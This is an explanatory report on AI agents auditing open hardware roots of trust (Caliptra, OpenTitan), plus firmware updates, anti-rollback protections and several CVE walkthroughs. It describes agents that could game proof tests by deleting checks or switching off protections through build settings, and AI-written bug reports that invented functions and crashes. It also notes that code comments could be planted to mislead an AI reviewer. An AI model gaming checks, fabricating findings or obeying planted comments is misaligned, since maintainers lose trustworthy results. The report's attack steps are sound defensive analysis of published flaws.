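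### From source file to proof test

Mjolnir works through a project in six stages:

1. A "Project Expert" agent reads the documentation and build files, then summarises the boot stages, the trust boundaries and the deliberate patterns that look like bugs. Later agents receive this summary and can ask the Project Expert questions. They also receive a threat model of at most 90 lines.
2. An auditor agent examines each source file and lists possible bugs. The auditors work in parallel and can search the rest of the code.
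3. Another agent merges findings that have the same cause.
4. A sceptical reviewer tries to reject each finding. To call a bug exploitable, it must build a step-by-step argument from the source code, and it must assume that any code it cannot find is safe.
5. For each surviving finding, an agent writes a test that triggers the bug and runs it in the project's own test system. For Caliptra's firmware, this can include a software model of the hardware. For RTL, it is a Verilator simulation of individual modules.
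6. The reviewer examines the finding again, along with the test and its output.

An agent could fake a proof by deleting a security check and then showing that the check is missing. Mjolnir therefore accepts a test only if the test ran and the agent changed only test code. But build files count as test code, so an agent could still switch off a protection through a compiler setting. The final review is supposed to catch such tricks, but MacDonald and colleagues did not audit every test by hand.

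A failed test does not by itself close a finding. Mjolnir never glitches real hardware, so it cannot demonstrate the effect of missing glitch protection, and such findings stay open as unverified.

### The 64 confirmed findings

MacDonald and colleagues scanned five of their six targets once each, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a relatively cheap Google model.

| Target | Lines of code | Findings left after review | Confirmed by maintainers | Cost |
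|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra MCU ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 10 | 9 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra DPE | 14,300 | 0 | 0 | $39.36 |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47.34 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146.16 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 | $60.46 |

The five scans cost about $407 and produced 27 confirmed findings, or roughly $15 each, not counting the maintainers' time.

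The five bugs in OpenTitan's RTL are the most striking result, because that project's hardware has already been through years of simulation, formal proofs and outside research. Each bug has a working proof test. The details are still under embargo, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the bugs are.

The empty row for DPE, Caliptra's identity service, is harder to interpret. The developers may have cleaned up the code well since NCC Group reported 11 findings there in 2023. But Mjolnir's auditors proposed seven bugs, and nobody checked whether the reviewer was right to reject them all.

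The remaining 37 confirmed findings are in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which the researchers scanned three times with each of three models. They counted a bug again each time another run reported it, so there are fewer than 37 distinct bugs. They did not correct for this, but their data on where the findings lie allow a rough estimate. The 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash correspond to 16 distinct issues. Gemini 4 Argon, a more expensive Google model, could add at most 10, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most one. That gives between 16 and 27 distinct bugs in the runtime, and between 43 and 54 across all six targets. These figures are approximate because the matching treats findings within 10 lines of each other as the same issue.

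### How often the findings were right

For the runtime firmware, MacDonald and colleagues compared Mjolnir with a single agent that had a general security prompt and no reviewer. Three Caliptra maintainers labelled the findings. The table shows the main set-ups, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash unless another model is listed.

| Set-up | Findings per run | Confirmed, of those labelled | Cost per run |
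|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir | 8 | 24 of 24 | $180.03 |
| Mjolnir without the threat model | 7 | 16 of 21 | $162.02 |
| Mjolnir without the Project Expert | 8.3 | 20 of 25 | $214.57 |
| Single agent, whole directory | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | $3.50 |
| Single agent, one file at a time | 33 | 9 of 12 | $4.60 |
| Mjolnir with Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 | $31.16 |
| Mjolnir with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | $7.62 |

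Information about the project seems to help Mjolnir avoid false alarms. Without the threat model or the Project Expert, it reported false findings that the full version rejected, such as a documented trust rule labeled as an authentication bypass.

The score of 24 out of 24 is uncertain because maintainers often disagreed about the labels. Those who labelled the same finding agreed only 51% of the time. They disagreed about six of these 24, and the researchers settled all six in Mjolnir's favour. Without the disputed findings, Mjolnir scores 18 out of 18 and the best single agent scores 81.8%, probably 9 out of 11. Only two of those 29 findings would be false alarms, and both would come from the single agent by chance about one time in seven.

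It is also easier to get a perfect score by reporting very few findings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 97% of the candidates that reached its first review and kept about one finding per run. The single agent that read one file at a time reported 33 per run. If three-quarters of those were real, it reported about 25 real findings per run, three times as many as Mjolnir, for a fortieth of the price. Some may be duplicates, though, and none came with a test.

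Several of Mjolnir's developers have close ties to the projects. One is affiliated with Caliptra, and Miguel Osorio and Timothy Trippel had worked on earlier tools for testing OpenTitan. Their knowledge probably improved the threat models, so a team that knows a project less well might get worse results. The blind labelling limits the bias, but the researchers settled the disputes themselves.

### Known bugs that the agents missed

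To measure how many bugs Mjolnir misses, which precision does not capture, MacDonald and colleagues ran it on the Caliptra release that contained the 34 known bugs. The agents had no internet access, and the fixes were newer than the two Gemini models' training data, so the models were unlikely to have had access to them. In the table, "single agent" refers to whichever of four single-agent set-ups found the most bugs with each model.

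| Bugs | Total | Flash: Mjolnir | Flash: single agent | Argon: Mjolnir | Argon: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a CVE | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without a CVE | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Hardening fixes | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Auditors using Flash, the weaker model, proposed 18 of the 34 known bugs, and those using Argon proposed 19. The reviewer spares maintainers false alarms, but it also rejected some real bugs. With Flash it rejected eight, nearly half of those the auditors had found, compared with only two with Argon. The eight included CVE-2026-11835, the secure-boot bypass in Caliptra's ROM.

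Argon's two rejections are easier to defend. Both concerned secrets left in memory, and the reviewer reasoned that Caliptra's firmware gives an attacker no separate way to read that memory. Caliptra's developers still chose to erase the secrets.

Each set-up ran only once in this test, and results vary a lot between runs. In five scans of the runtime firmware with Flash, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues. Only three appeared in every scan, and 16 appeared in just one. On average, a third of the issues in a scan appeared in no other, so a sixth scan would probably have added about three new ones. Mjolnir's lead over the single agent, 10 bugs to 7 with Flash, could therefore be due to chance. A fairer comparison would give both the same budget, since one Mjolnir scan of the runtime firmware with Flash costs as much as about 40 runs of the single agent.

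### What agreement between two scans can show

The known bugs can be used to check whether the overlap estimate, which compares the lists of two audit teams, also works for AI agents. The calculation here uses counts from MacDonald and colleagues but is not theirs.

Of the 22 bugs that developers fixed without a CVE, Mjolnir found 6 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Both scans missed 10, so together they found 12, which means that all 6 of Flash's bugs were among Argon's 12. The standard capture-recapture formula estimates the total as

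*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 6 × 12 / 6 = 12

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each finder reports and *m* is the number they share. Flash found half of Argon's bugs, but only 27% of all 22. Someone who had only the two lists would have concluded that no bugs remained, when at least 10 did.

If the two scans had been independent, they would have had only about three bugs in common (6 × 12 / 22). But both used the same prompts, threat model and stages, with models from the same company, so they tended to find and miss the same bugs. The bugs they both missed mostly required knowledge of an outside standard or of what state the hardware keeps after a reset. For example, a US government standard for cryptographic modules requires the two halves of a certain kind of AES key to differ. Caliptra did not check this, but its code looks correct to a reader who doesn't know the standard.

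Agreement between similar tools is therefore poor evidence that few bugs remain. A second scan with the same tool is still useful, but a reviewer who works differently is more likely to find what the first scan missed.

AI agents from different companies can find the same flaw. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI pipeline found a critical bug in EDK II, the open code behind most computers' start-up firmware, in May 2026. An Anthropic model found the bug independently in early September, before its disclosure in October. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how the company helped to patch it. EDK II is not a root of trust, but the case shows that AI tools can find a bug that has been in public code for 18 years. It also shows a weakness of embargoes, because two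 teams found the bug within about four months of each other, and an attacker with a similar model might also have found it before it was disclosed.

### Scanning every proposed change

Three root-of-trust repositories also use Mjolnir to check proposed changes, and it scanned more than 800 such changes in four months. It audits only the files a developer has changed, ignores old bugs in functions the developer did not touch, and can post its findings as review comments.

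This is probably the most useful time to find a bug, since the code has not yet been released or built into a chip. However, MacDonald and colleagues do not report how many bugs these scans caught or how many false alarms developers had to dismiss. They also assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents. In an open project, a stranger can propose a change containing a comment written to mislead an AI reviewer, so a person still has to read the code.

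Scanning the runtime firmware cost $31 with Argon and $180 with Flash, even though Argon's list price for uncached input is more than twice Flash's. Flash searched and reread the code so often that it took in 5.4 times as much text as Argon. Safety refusals were rare, with 11 in 34 runs, even though the agents were writing attacks.

### Repairing hardware bugs

Maintainers also have to fix what the agents find. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair hardware bugs. Its 417 tasks come from past fixes in six open hardware projects, including 245 from OpenTitan and 16 from Caliptra. For each task, an agent received the whole repository and a description of the bug, and had up to six hours to write a fix. The researchers then checked the agent's fix with a test that failed on the original faulty code and passed with the developers' own fix.

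The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, solved 70.7% of the 417 tasks at an average cost of $1.81. It repaired 15 of the 16 Caliptra bugs but only 157 of the 245 OpenTitan bugs (64%). All seven models failed on the same 45 tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

Cui and colleagues trace the failures to three kinds of mistake:

- Some agents changed the module where the symptom appeared, although the cause was elsewhere.
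- Some found the right place but misunderstood how signals interact from one clock cycle to the next.
- Others corrected the RTL but forgot the files that have to match it. In one OpenTitan task, several agents repaired the logic of a register but did not update its separate description file.

OpenTitan's bugs were harder partly because they often involved several modules and a complicated test system.

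These scores do not show that agents can safely repair a root of trust. Most of the tasks concern ordinary hardware errors, and the fixes were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The tests also simulate the RTL and check whether the circuit behaves correctly. OpenTitan's flash-erase command would have passed such a test even though synthesis had weakened its protection against faults. An agent's fix for a missing countermeasure would need the same netlist checks and laboratory tests as a human engineer's.

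### Caspia's claim about Caliptra

Some AI-assisted audits are much harder to assess. In May 2026, Caspia (2026), which sells the RTL analysis tool CODAx, announced that an audit of Caliptra had identified 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority findings. The press release describes them as footholds an attacker needs to take control of a device.

Caspia gives details of only one type of problem, in which an injected fault can too easily change a control circuit's state code. OpenTitan's sparse encoding is meant to prevent this. The weakness can be real, but its importance depends on which circuit has it, what the circuit allows in the altered state, and whether another check would detect the change. Caspia does not name the circuits, explain how it decides that an item is critical, or describe a successful attack.

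Caspia said it was sharing the results with "the appropriate contacts in the industry". Caliptra's maintainers do not appear to have responded publicly. The Caliptra CVEs from the summer of 2026 concern the ROM and firmware, so they neither support nor contradict a claim about RTL. Without a list of the findings or a response from the maintainers, the figure of 10 is only a vendor's description of its own product's output, so it isn't comparable with Mjolnir's 64, which maintainers examined one by one.

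### The work that machine reports create

Someone has to read every report, whether or not the bug is real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the effect on curl, the widely used data-transfer program he maintains. At first, many AI-written reports were entirely made up, including one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. The project stopped paying bug bounties on 1 February 2026.

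By October, the invented reports had become rare, but many better ones had replaced them. Many of these were technically correct but described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and different people using the same tools reported the same problem. Few reports include a fix. According to Stenberg, each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer.

Other projects have similar problems. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions hit large projects hardest, and maintainers of these projects ranked burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

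For a root of trust, the maintainers' time can easily cost more than the scan. The single agent that reads one file at a time costs $4.60 to run, but if each finding takes half a day to assess, its 33 findings would take more than 16 working days. Mjolnir's eight findings would take four days, so the extra $175 would be well spent if the goal were to save maintainers' time. However, the project would miss some real bugs because the reviewer discards them.

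Filtering on this scale is becoming common. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks projects should rely less on outside reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that maintainers and attackers can now run the same models as outside researchers, so the scarce skill is judging which findings are real. He suggests that projects run their own AI analysis in their automatic tests, much as the three repositories do with Mjolnir.

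This makes sense for reports that come straight from a widely available model, but less sense for reports from people with different knowledge, such as the specialists who noticed the weakness in OpenTitan's mask generator.

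## How fixes reach chips already made

How much finding a bug helps the owner of a finished chip depends on which layer the bug is in. The table lists the layers from easiest to hardest to repair.

| Caliptra | OpenTitan | Repair in a finished chip |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Owner's firmware, from BL0 onwards | Signed update, which Caliptra can load without restarting the machine |
| FMC | ROM_EXT | Signed update and a restart |
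| Boot ROM | Boot ROM | Usually none, though other parts of the chip may be able to block an attack |
| RTL | RTL | None, though firmware can sometimes work around a faulty circuit |

At least seven of the 34 security bugs that MacDonald and colleagues listed for Caliptra 2.1.0 affect the boot ROM, so updates can fully fix at most 27 of them in a finished chip. An update could fix the three of OpenTitan's eight embargoed findings that are in ROM_EXT. The other five are hardware bugs, and any that exist in the chip now on sale would require a workaround or a new chip.

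### Replacing Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra can replace its runtime while the rest of the machine keeps working, which CHIPS Alliance (2024) calls a "hitless" update. The runtime restarts Caliptra's own processor, and the ROM checks the new image much as it would after a power cycle. If the image fails the check, the ROM starts the old firmware again and reports an error, so the operator has to confirm afterwards which version is running. The operator also has to write the new image to the machine's permanent storage, or the next restart will bring back the old one.

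Only the runtime can change this way. The ROM checks each new image against the FMC's hash, the hash of the owner's key and the index numbers of the vendor's signing keys, all recorded at the last cold boot, and rejects an image that does not match. Fixing the FMC or switching to a new signing key after a leak therefore requires a cold boot.

Updates can also lock a machine out of its own data. An operator can encrypt a secret so that only a machine with a particular update history can open it. If a machine went from version A to B to C without a restart, its history, and therefore its key, differs from that of a machine that started directly with C. Before a restart, the operator has to re-encrypt the secret for the key the machine will have afterwards.

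Caliptra can predict that key if only the host chip's other firmware is changing. It cannot predict the key for a different version of its own firmware, so the operator has to install that version with a hitless update first. A hitless update cannot deliver an FMC fix, so in that case the operator would apparently need a separate way to recover the secret.

### Version numbers and compatibility

Caliptra's RTL, ROM, FMC and runtime each have a three-part version number, such as 2.1.1. The first two parts identify a set of features, and the third goes up with each round of bug fixes. ROM 2.1.1 and runtime 2.1.1 are therefore different programs, and a flaw in one may not exist in the other. Caliptra publishes the combinations that work together:

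| Hardware | ROM | Compatible firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 or 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.0.2 or a later 2.0 version | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The owner of a chip with 1.0 hardware and ROM can install 1.2 firmware and get its fixes and most of its new commands. The 1.2 ROM needs 1.1 hardware, so the integrator cannot include it even in a new batch of the same chip. Without that ROM, the chip lacks one 1.2 feature, which lets software fetch the request for the device's identity certificate later.

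The 2.x versions are less flexible because a chip with 2.0 hardware cannot run 2.1 firmware. Its owner depends on the maintainers to copy each fix into the older branch. According to Caliptra's record, the maintainers did this for CVE-2026-5818, the flaw in the check of the MCU's firmware.

### From a release to a running server

A new Caliptra release contains source code that the public can read, but a server in a data centre cannot use it until several companies have acted:

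1. The integrator builds the firmware, tests it on its own chip and signs it.
2. If the chip also has an owner's key, the owner signs the same image. The ROM then requires both signatures.
3. A server maker may combine the image with firmware for other parts of the machine and test the whole package.
4. The cloud operator tries the package on a few machines, then installs it on the rest and schedules any restarts.

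A cloud company that designs its own chips, as Google and Microsoft do, can carry out most of these steps itself. A smaller operator that buys finished servers has to wait for its suppliers, even if its engineers read about the fix the day it is released.

CVE records give dates only for the beginning of this process. The record for CVE-2026-5818, for example, does not show when integrators signed the fix or when operators installed it. OpenPRoT's draft policy allows about 60 days for updates, but this is a target rather than a measurement of how long they take.

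The delays in getting fixes to chips already made are probably longer than those Hasan and colleagues measured for Java libraries. Cloud operators could measure the delays for their own chips precisely, because attestation already gives them the version on each machine.

### Stopping a return to old firmware

Runtime 2.1.0 still has valid signatures after a machine installs the fix, so an attacker who controls the machine's storage could reinstall the old version and exploit CVE-2026-5818. To prevent this, the chip keeps a minimum security version number in write-once fuses, and the ROM rejects any image with a lower number.

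CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* explains how the fuses store this number. A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the chip counts the ones. A minimum of 3 is stored as 00000111, and raising it to 4 sets one more bit, giving 00001111. If the power fails during the change, the number may stay the same but cannot go down. Integrators should store each bit three times and treat it as a 1 if any copy is a 1, because a worn or badly written fuse is much more likely to read as 0.

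Raising the minimum too early is risky because an operator may find a fault in the new firmware and want to go back. For some components, the integrator can release version 10 with a minimum of 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 available during the rollout. Caliptra's own firmware and the MCU's runtime don't have a separate minimum setting. Once the ROM has authenticated an image with a higher number, the chip raises the minimum to match it. An integrator who wants to keep the old version available therefore has to give the new one the same number, then release it again with a higher number when the rollout is complete. If an integrator raises the minimum by mistake, the only remedy is newer firmware that meets it.

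Caliptra still gives a security version number of zero to the versions that fix CVE-2026-5818. If an integrator keeps that number when it signs the image, the hardware's rollback protection goes unused, and the ROM will accept the vulnerable version as well as the fixed one.

CHIPS Alliance's documents also conflict over a fuse that turns off anti-rollback protection. The main Caliptra specification offers it to vendors that prefer to control old versions through a separate chip on the circuit board, but the anti-rollback specification forbids setting it on production devices. Caliptra includes the fuse's state in its measurements, so a remote verifier can tell whether the vendor set it.

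#### Keys that old firmware cannot compute

Caliptra's ROM gives firmware a second reason not to go backwards. CHIPS Alliance describes a "key ladder", which assigns a different key to each security version number *n*. With *f* a one-way function, the keys are related by

*k*ₙ₋₁ = *f*(*k*ₙ)

The ROM starts at the top of the ladder and applies *f* once for each step down to the current firmware's version number. Firmware at version 4 can apply *f* again to get the key for version 3 and read the data protected under it. An attacker who reinstalls version 3 cannot access data protected under version 4, because the older firmware cannot reverse *f*.

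After a hitless update, which needs no restart, the ROM provides the key for the lowest version that has run since the last cold boot. A machine that moves from version 3 to 4 this way therefore keeps the version 3 key. This is sensible because an attacker may have taken over version 3 before the update and left something in memory. The operator can install the fix without a restart but needs a cold boot to get the new key.

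### OpenTitan's replaceable first stage

Nobody can update OpenTitan's ROM, so the project's developers put much of the early boot code in ROM_EXT, which the Silicon Creator can fix with a signed update. The chip's owner can replace BL0 and later firmware, but has to wait for the Silicon Creator to sign a repaired ROM_EXT.

The two copies of ROM_EXT make updates safer because an update program can overwrite one and leave the other as a fallback. But if the fallback is an old version with a known flaw, an attacker who can write to the flash memory could damage the new copy and make the ROM use the old one. Replacing both copies or raising the minimum version would prevent this.

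In OpenTitan, the owner's firmware can send ROM_EXT requests to change which firmware copy boots next, the minimum firmware security version, or the device's owner. In Caliptra's subsystem design, only the ROM can raise a minimum, and only when a signed image specifies it, so compromised runtime code cannot choose the value. OpenTitan's method gives the owner more control over the timing, but ROM_EXT has to check each request carefully, because an attacker who could raise the minimum above the newest available version could make the chip reject all of the owner's firmware.

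### CVE-2026-11835: a flaw in the update check

One of Caliptra's ROM flaws was in the code that checks hitless updates. It affects chips in subsystem mode, where the MCU helps deliver firmware. In version 2.1, Caliptra's mailbox in this mode holds only 16,384 bytes (16 KiB). The keys and signatures at the front of a firmware image alone take up 16,588 bytes, so the image has to go in a staging area elsewhere on the chip. This is probably why the flaw affects ROM 2.1 but not 2.0.

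The integrator sets the correct address of the staging area in hardware. According to Caliptra's record, the ROM accepted an address from the caller without comparing it with that setting. An attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker takes control of the MCU's firmware and puts a genuine, signed Caliptra image in memory that the MCU can still change.
2. The attacker requests a hitless update and supplies the address of that memory.
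3. The ROM checks the signatures and hashes, finds them correct and records the measurement.
4. The attacker changes the code in memory.
5. The ROM copies the altered code into Caliptra's instruction memory and runs it.

Attestation still reports the hash of the genuine image. Caliptra derives the runtime's secret from that measurement, so the altered code should also receive the genuine runtime's keys. Even an attacker who already controls the MCU gains a lot, because Caliptra is supposed to report on the MCU's firmware and everything else the chip has started. With Caliptra's keys, the attacker can sign false statements about all of it.

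The altered code is only in working memory, which the ROM clears at a cold boot. The attacker would have to take over the MCU and repeat the attack after each cold boot.

Caliptra gave the flaw a severity of 5.6, partly because the attack needs high privileges and careful timing. It also assumed that the flaw has no effect on systems beyond Caliptra. That assumption is hard to accept because the flaw hides an attack from remote verifiers, and a customer who trusts the false report might send decryption keys to the machine. Caliptra assumed a high impact on other systems for CVE-2026-5818, which lets unauthorised firmware run on the MCU. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation in its assessment of CVE-2026-11835.

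#### Which ROM versions are safe

Caliptra lists ROM 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as unaffected, and the National Vulnerability Database gives the same affected range. The OSV entry lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the first fixed one, possibly because OSV's converter misparsed the phrase "2.1.0 through 2.1.1" in the description. Integrators should follow Caliptra's record and treat 2.1.1 as vulnerable.

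None of these records lists a chip that contains the affected ROM. The dates suggest that many integrators could still act when Caliptra published the flaw in August 2026. CHIPS Alliance announced the 2.1 hardware in October 2025, and OSV's entry lists affected code releases from 7 February to 19 March 2026. OpenTitan's first chip took eight months from frozen RTL to validated samples, and another two years to reach products. At a similar pace, a chip that used ROM 2.1.0 from the start would not have been on sale by August, although a company might already have sent the design for manufacture.

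A company that has not reached tape-out can switch to ROM 2.1.2 and keep the rest of its design, because all 2.1 hardware, ROM and firmware versions are compatible. The new ROM does not fix chips that already contain ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1.

#### Protecting finished chips

Caliptra's record lists no workaround. OpenCVE recommends restricting access to the staging memory, which could work if the chip's internal bus has programmable filters. The integrator could use them to prevent Caliptra from reading firmware from anywhere else, which would replace the check missing from the ROM. The integrator would also have to stop the MCU from changing the staging memory during an update.

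Such filters help only if the attacker cannot switch them off. The attack starts from control of the MCU's firmware, so the chip must set and lock the filters before that firmware starts. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* gives similar advice about the registers that control access to Caliptra's mailbox. It also requires each component on the bus to have a unique identity, without which a filter could not reliably distinguish the MCU from an authorised component. If a chip has no suitable filters, or its own unchangeable ROM leaves them open, the integrator cannot add this protection later.

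Firmware updates can still make the attack harder to start. Runtime 2.1.0 contains CVE-2026-5818, which could let an attacker load unauthorised MCU firmware and gain the access needed to exploit the ROM flaw. Runtime 2.1.1 fixes this vulnerability. Keeping the MCU's firmware up to date and raising its minimum version would block other ways to gain that access.

A new runtime might also be able to reject a suspicious update, because the runtime starts the reset that leads to the faulty check. Whether this is safe depends on how the ROM obtains the address after the reset, so integrators would need to test it on their own chips.

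### Patching a ROM

Some chip makers include a way to correct the ROM after manufacture. In a typical design, the maker writes a few corrections into one-time-programmable memory. At start-up, the chip loads a list of ROM addresses from that memory. When the processor fetches an instruction from one of those addresses, the hardware supplies a replacement, often a jump to longer corrected code. To fix a flaw like CVE-2026-11835, a patch would need to compare two addresses and reject the update if they differed.

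Backslash Security's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code* presents unpatchable ROM code as a recognised hardware weakness. It recommends supporting patches at the next boot, in the field or during manufacture, but rates next-boot patches as only "moderate" in effectiveness. The memory that holds patches has limited space, and if it is write-once, the maker cannot remove a faulty patch.

Patching also creates a new way to attack the chip. The ROM holds the chip's most trusted code, and anyone who can replace an instruction in it may be able to remove its signature check. In 2021, the server company Oxide found that NXP's LPC55 microcontrollers contained undocumented patching hardware, which software without special privileges could use to change the ROM's behaviour.

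OpenTitan avoids this risk by keeping its ROM unchangeable, but that means the ROM can't be repaired. The main fuses that CHIPS Alliance lists for Caliptra's ROM hold keys, version numbers and security settings, with no space for patches. An integrator may still be able to patch the host chip's own ROM, which is outside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance requires the host to measure all its changeable code and configuration, which should include any patches. A verifier could then tell a repaired chip from one that still has the flaw.

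### New steppings

If neither a patch nor a workaround is possible, the manufacturer has to make a corrected version of the chip, called a new stepping. A chip consists of transistors under several layers of metal wiring, and the factory uses a separate mask, a kind of stencil, for each layer. Designers can arrange a ROM so that its contents depend on only one or two of the wiring masks. The manufacturer can then correct the ROM by replacing only those masks, which is cheaper and faster than replacing the full set.

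An RTL bug may also need only new wiring if the designers left spare gates nearby. A larger correction, such as an added masking circuit, needs new transistors and therefore a nearly complete set of photomasks.

Espressif's *[ROM-764] Secure Boot Verification Failure Caused by Incorrect Buffer Address in ROM* describes a bug in microcontrollers from Espressif, a Chinese chip company. The ROM puts data for the secure-boot check at an address where the processor cannot write, so the check may fail even if the firmware is genuine. Espressif corrected the ROM in chip revision 3.1, but its only workaround for revision 3.0 is to leave secure boot off.

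Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) describes a flaw in how several chip families check signatures at boot. For chips already in use, the company recommends encrypting the flash memory and restricting the serial connection that can rewrite it. These measures do not repair the signature check, but they make it harder for an attacker to install code that would exploit it. The flaw does not affect updates that the application itself verifies.

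A new stepping usually takes months. Raspberry Pi released its corrected RP2350 about seven months after the prize contest closed, and a data-centre processor is a much larger and more complicated chip. A new stepping also lets the integrator change secrets built into the circuit, though chips from the earlier stepping keep the old ones. In Caliptra, these secrets can include the key that hides the root secret stored in each device's fuses. CHIPS Alliance lets each company decide whether to change this key between steppings, but it expects any key shared by every chip to lose its value within a few years at most.

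### Rejecting old versions through attestation

A remote verifier can refuse to trust a machine that lacks a fix, although it cannot install the fix itself. Caliptra's certificates contain the firmware's hash, its security version number and the minimum version set in the chip's fuses. A cloud customer could require the repaired firmware before sending any decryption keys. The customer could also require that the minimum version has been raised, which would show that the chip can no longer return to the old firmware.

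Hitless updates make this more complicated, because a machine may have run vulnerable code earlier without restarting. Suppose version B has a known flaw and the machine now runs version C. The current measurement looks the same whether the machine went from A to B to C or straight from A to C. Caliptra therefore also keeps a running history, which it updates with each new measurement *m*:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ)

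The machine supplies a list of the versions it has run, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the list leaves out B, the result will not match the value that Caliptra signed. Version B could have changed the records of other components while it was running, but it could not remove itself from this history. A cautious verifier can reject the machine until it has cold booted.

All this depends on the ROM and the current runtime being uncompromised. In the CVE-2026-11835 attack, the altered runtime has the genuine runtime's keys, reads out the history, and signs the certificate that contains it. It could therefore falsely report that no update had taken place since the last cold boot.

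The verifier also can't identify the affected ROM by its hash, because the ROM's first measurements cover the FMC, the signing keys and settings such as the debug state, but not the ROM itself. To avoid these chips, the verifier would have to recognise them from the identity certificates that manufacturers issue for each device. A manufacturer could revoke the certificates of every chip with the faulty ROM, but this would also shut out machines whose bus filters already block the attack. It could instead publish, by serial number, which ROM each chip contains and whether the filters are in place, and let each customer decide.

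## Comparison with closed roots of trust

Most computers and phones still depend on roots of trust whose code and circuits the vendor keeps secret. Reviewers and attackers have found serious flaws in these closed designs too. Useful points of comparison with OpenTitan and Caliptra are who found each flaw, how long it had gone unnoticed, and whether owners of finished chips could get a fix.

### The arguments over openness

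The main argument for publishing a design is that more people can look for flaws in it, including people who know something its designers don't, such as the academics who noticed the weakness in OpenTitan's mask generator. Sceptics reply that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will review it. Few people can review RTL, many of the tools for testing it are expensive, and a flaw can go unnoticed for years in public code.

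Supporters also argue that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for military ciphers in 1883. Opponents can accept this principle and still point out that keeping a strong design secret slows attackers down. Nasahl and colleagues, who strengthened OpenTitan's fault protection, concede that attackers can search a published design for weak points. Ledger Donjon used published code to choose the target for its laser attack on TROPIC01.

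Secrecy generally protects RTL for longer than firmware. An attacker can often extract firmware from a device and work out what it does, or compare two versions of an update. Reconstructing RTL is much harder because the attacker has to image the chip layer by layer. Publishing RTL therefore gives both attackers and outside defenders more new information than publishing firmware does.

Open code also lets outsiders check fixes. In July 2024, the chip maker Infineon offered Roche, who had found a flaw in its chips, a sample with the corrected software. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that he declined because he could hardly confirm the fix without the source code, and left the job to the certification laboratories, which can see it. Even public RTL would not have let him check everything, since synthesis can weaken a correct fix.

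Closed vendors can point to in-depth reviews they fund themselves. Kodalapura, who leads offensive security research on confidential computing at Intel, describes five internal "hackathons" on a single technology that found 76 vulnerabilities. This is substantial work, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were or what the reviewers missed.

A simple model shows when publication is most useful. Suppose defenders find a particular flaw at an average rate of *d* per year, and attackers find it at a rate of *a*. The chance that an attacker finds it first is

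*a* / (*a* + *d*)

If publication doubles the rates at which both attackers and defenders find a flaw, the chance that attackers find it first stays the same, and the average time until someone finds it halves. Before tape-out, however, attackers have no chips to attack, while defenders can still repair the design. If defenders find the flaw at a rate of *d* per year, the chance that it survives *T* years of their work is *e*^(−*dT*). With *d* = 0.5 and *T* = 2, this is 37%, and doubling *d* cuts it to 14%.

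The argument for openness is much weaker when the flaw is in the boot ROM of a finished chip. The owner may have no way to repair it even if a defender finds it first, so faster discovery mostly helps attackers and the buyers of the next chip. Publishing a design early is therefore easier to justify than publishing it only once the chips ship.

### Closed code reviewed under agreement

A vendor that keeps its source closed to the public can still show it to a large customer, work with that customer's security team and let the customer publish the results. AMD and Intel have both done this with Google.

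The AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm processor inside AMD's server chips, verifies the first start-up code and manages the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines. AMD gave Google the source code and production samples for a review of the chips codenamed Milan. According to Forshaw (2022), the reviewers found 19 issues, and AMD fixed them.

*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes several months of code review, fuzzing and hardware tests. One flaw was that a firmware command for writing a customer's secret into a virtual machine did not check that the machine's encryption key was loaded. A malicious host could unload the key just before the call, and the firmware would write the secret to memory unencrypted.

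Another flaw involved a 20-kilobyte working area that the firmware did not clear between commands. One command could be tricked into calculating an authentication code over 16 bytes more than it had encrypted, so the code also covered leftovers from an earlier command. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker arranges for the 16 leftover bytes to contain 15 known bytes and one secret byte.
2. The firmware returns an authentication code that depends on all 16.
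3. The attacker tries the 256 possible values of the secret byte until the code matches.
4. The attacker moves the window along by one byte and repeats the process.

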